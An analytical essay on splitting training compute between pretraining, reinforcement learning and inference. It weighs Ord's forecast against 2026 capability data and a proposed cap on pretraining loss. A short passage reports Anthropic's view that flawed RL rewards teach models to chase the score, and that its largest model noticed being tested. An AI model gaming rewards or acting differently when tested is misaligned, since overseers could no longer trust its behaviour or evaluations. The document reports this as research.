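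In the last row, pretraining and RL compute each grow 32-fold, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. The extra pretraining adds 1.5a and the extra RL adds 0.5a, for a total of 2a, the same as a 100-fold increase in pretraining alone. So even at Ord's exchange rate, scaling RL alongside pretraining cuts the required growth from 100-fold to 32-fold.

The derivation's first line assumes that both curves stay straight and that the two gains add up. But pass rates flatten as they near a ceiling, and in the chess study the gains did not just add up, because more pretraining also made the RL curve steeper. Even so, the best shares predicted for RL in that study, 20 to 28% for most models, were close to the ones derived here.

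The formula gives RL's share of spending, and its share of FLOP is lower because RL costs more per FLOP. If RL costs twice as much per FLOP, a quarter of the budget buys 14% of the FLOP. A moderate departure from the best split makes little difference. With Ord's figures, spending half the budget on RL gives the same result as dividing a 12% smaller budget optimally.

### When pretraining cannot grow

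The costs become absurd only if pretraining stalls, as Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on the forum LessWrong, argued in a comment on Ord's essay. If developers use RL and pretraining at a similar scale, weak returns to RL mean only that RL doesn't speed up progress much beyond what pretraining would deliver anyway, and it hardly matters how weak they are. Ord assumed that pretraining had stalled, since he wrote that RL let the scaling era continue afterward.

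In the formula, if pretraining compute stops growing, the gain from each tenfold increase in budget eventually falls from a + b to b. The fraction that remains, b/(a + b), is also the best share of the budget to spend on RL. Progress from compute would slow to a quarter of its former rate with Ord's figures and to 40% with Hilton's most favourable one.

Nesov expects natural text to run out when pretraining reaches about 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, while RL can probably go on using more compute. Under the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens of text per weight, and at 6 FLOP per weight per token, a model pretrained with 10²⁷ FLOP would have about 3 trillion weights and train on 58 trillion tokens. At 10²⁸ FLOP it would train on about 180 trillion, 12 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Ord put the pretraining compute of models in 2025 at around 10²⁵ FLOP, which would let it grow 100 to 1,000 times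 before the text ran out.

Pretraining can also keep improving despite a shortage of text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the improvement from data came from new ways of extracting and filtering text, as well as from collecting more of it. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP and the benchmarks were fairly easy, so the factors may differ for large models.

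Nesov also gave a reason to spend more compute on RL. Some skills are missing from natural text, and a model can learn them only by practising in an environment built for the task. Even if the best share for RL were 5% on skills that both methods can teach, Nesov argued, developers might spend 70% of their compute on RL because the skills only RL can teach matter more. Using the formula with Ord's figures, a developer who spends 70% on RL does as well on the shared skills as one who splits a 35% smaller budget optimally. A company could reasonably accept that loss for a model that can operate a spreadsheet or a laboratory instrument. A high RL share at a leading company is therefore weak evidence about the returns to RL on ordinary benchmarks.

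### The cost of longer answers

According to Ord, once scaling both pretraining and reinforcement learning becomes too expensive, only inference is left to scale. A company trains a model once but pays for inference every time someone uses it. If most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from letting them write 30 times as many tokens, providing that gain costs 30 times as much per answer. AI companies already spend more on running their models than on training them.

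In the discussion that followed the essay, Ord noted that a typical subscriber pays less than a dollar a day. If a GPT-sized gain needs 1,000 times more inference, the same use would cost up to $1,000 a day, and Ord doubts that most people will pay more than about $10. Inference per question could then rise about tenfold, and after that only as fast as the cost per token falls, by his estimate roughly threefold a year. One reader objected that longer reasoning lets models do longer and more valuable tasks, for which customers will pay more. Ord thought this might be true in some industries, such as programming, but not for most users.

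Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the high cost of any particular task is temporary. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given task generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

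Costs fall partly because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, newer chips do more work per dollar, and models learn to reason in fewer words. Epoch AI cautions that models below some size may never become good agents, and that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the 30-fold cost of the first reasoning models' long answers would disappear in about a year and a half to two years. That answers Ord's argument for a user who wants last year's capability, but not for a company that wants to offer the newest, because each new level of capability starts at a high price. The company also can't simply spend these savings on longer answers from the same model, because part of the price drop comes from better-trained models, and someone has already paid for that training.

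The allocation formula extends to inference if we count the cost of all the answers a model will ever give. By Ord's conversions, the gains from ten times more pretraining, inference and RL are in the ratio 3:2:1. A developer who wants the most capable model for a fixed lifetime budget should therefore spend half on pretraining, a third on inference and a sixth on RL. A company that spends more on deployment than on all its training would get more capability for the same money by training more and having its model write shorter answers. This agrees with Ord's remark that tenfold more RL is very good value for a widely used model while spending on RL is small. However, the formula leaves out revenue, and a company has good reason to spend more on inference if each answer earns money.

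### The forecast after a year

If the end of cheap RL scaling had caused a general slowdown, the slowdown should have appeared in broad measures of ability during 2026. The usual measure is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years up to the end of 2025 as in the two years before, and the growth sped up around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived.

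The rise continued in 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, lists the scores that Anthropic published in December from its own version of the index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and its GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 176.4, a gain of about 17 points a year since o3's release. Epoch AI measured a similar gain of 16.6 points a year for the best models generally. Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, and a model it has not released scored 186.3.

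But these gains didn't come from RL alone, because pretraining also began to improve faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on unseen code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

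Ord's premise therefore fits the years before his essay better than the year after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the figures as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user suggests OpenAI failed to scale pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once, with plenty of unused compute. The data set is small, and Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

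The scores don't separate RL's effect from other causes of improvement, so they can't settle whether RL's returns ran out. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running set of notes begun in 2024, reports that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist suggests that each change may mark the start of large-scale RL there. If low-compute RL had given only a one-time lift, the trend should have returned to its old slope once the lift ended. OpenAI's trend has stayed at about the new slope, although better pretraining may have replaced RL as the cause in 2026.

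The second observation favours Ord. METR also found that the ECI's growth had sped up much less than the fall in loss, as 机器之心 reports. RL may have contributed less in 2026 while pretraining contributed more, as Ord's forecast would imply. Alternatively, a given drop in loss may now raise this index by fewer points than it used to.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and many used far less. He didn't say how much of that went to RL. If the figure covers both pretraining and RL, it limits how far Anthropic can have scaled up RL. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP for each stage, the next tenfold increase in RL alone would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. Most of these models used less than that and were still much stronger than their predecessors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer,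 credits better algorithms, which have improved so quickly that the compute of a single training run has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

The October 2025 forecast holds up on the price of scaling RL, since nothing published in 2026 shows a company getting a GPT-sized gain from RL compute alone. But it has predicted the pace of AI progress poorly, because companies had other ways to improve their models.

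### Gains at equal pretraining loss

OpenAI published its figures as part of a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure equivalent to the pretraining loss. Companies would agree on common limits to how low the loss may go, and would cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76.

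The measure leaves out RL entirely. Pachocki named this among the proposal's weaknesses, and it became the first of three objections from Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve in return, but argues that it makes a poor basis for a limit. The evidence includes groups of models with almost the same pretraining loss and very different scores, which 机器之心 lists:

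| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher.

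The nearly equal losses in the OpenAI rows support SemiAnalysis's report that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share a pretrained model, so o3's 22-point gain over GPT-4o came from RL, other later training and longer answers. If Ord's illustrative budget is right, that gain took only about a tenth more training compute. GPT-4.5, a larger pretrained model, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o.

The gains shrank quickly, though. Going from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points, and the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 added 6.5, part of which probably came from better methods. If each further tenfold increase added 6.5 points, RL alone would need about 360 times more compute every year to keep up with the general trend of 16.6 points a year. That estimate is rough because it rests on one pair of models, but it shows why a company would want pretraining to improve as well.

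Scores also rose at an unchanged loss across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, though by a smaller 10.5 points. Most of the rise came with 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model.

Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. They could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how they end pretraining. They could also pretrain smaller models and put much more compute into RL, or even move next-token training into the RL stage. Anthropic also points out that companies could use the time to find better training methods, as Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

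Kaplan thinks heavier RL carries more risk. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase the score. Flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misbehavior scores fell as pretrained model size increased, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested.

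If loss reached a limit, pretraining could no longer improve, which is the condition Ord's severe conclusion depends on. By the allocation formula, progress from compute would slow to between 25 and 40% of its former rate. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), Vladimir Ivanov estimated the effect from data on 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted their ECI scores to their release dates and the loss of their pretrained versions. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best models of this kind. The ratio is 52%, with a range of 35 to 75%, so a limit would at most halve the speed of progress if the result carried over to the leading companies.

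Ivanov's figure is higher than the formula's partly because it includes better RL methods and training tasks, which take little compute. Some of the developers in the sample may also still have been scaling RL from a small base, where growth takes little compute. Under a lasting limit, that advantage would run out, and the rate could fall towards the formula's. But the leading companies would have reason to move researchers from pretraining to RL, which could raise the rate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the limit but think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further RL to produce an AI researcher better than any human. That AI could find ways to build stronger models without crossing the limit.
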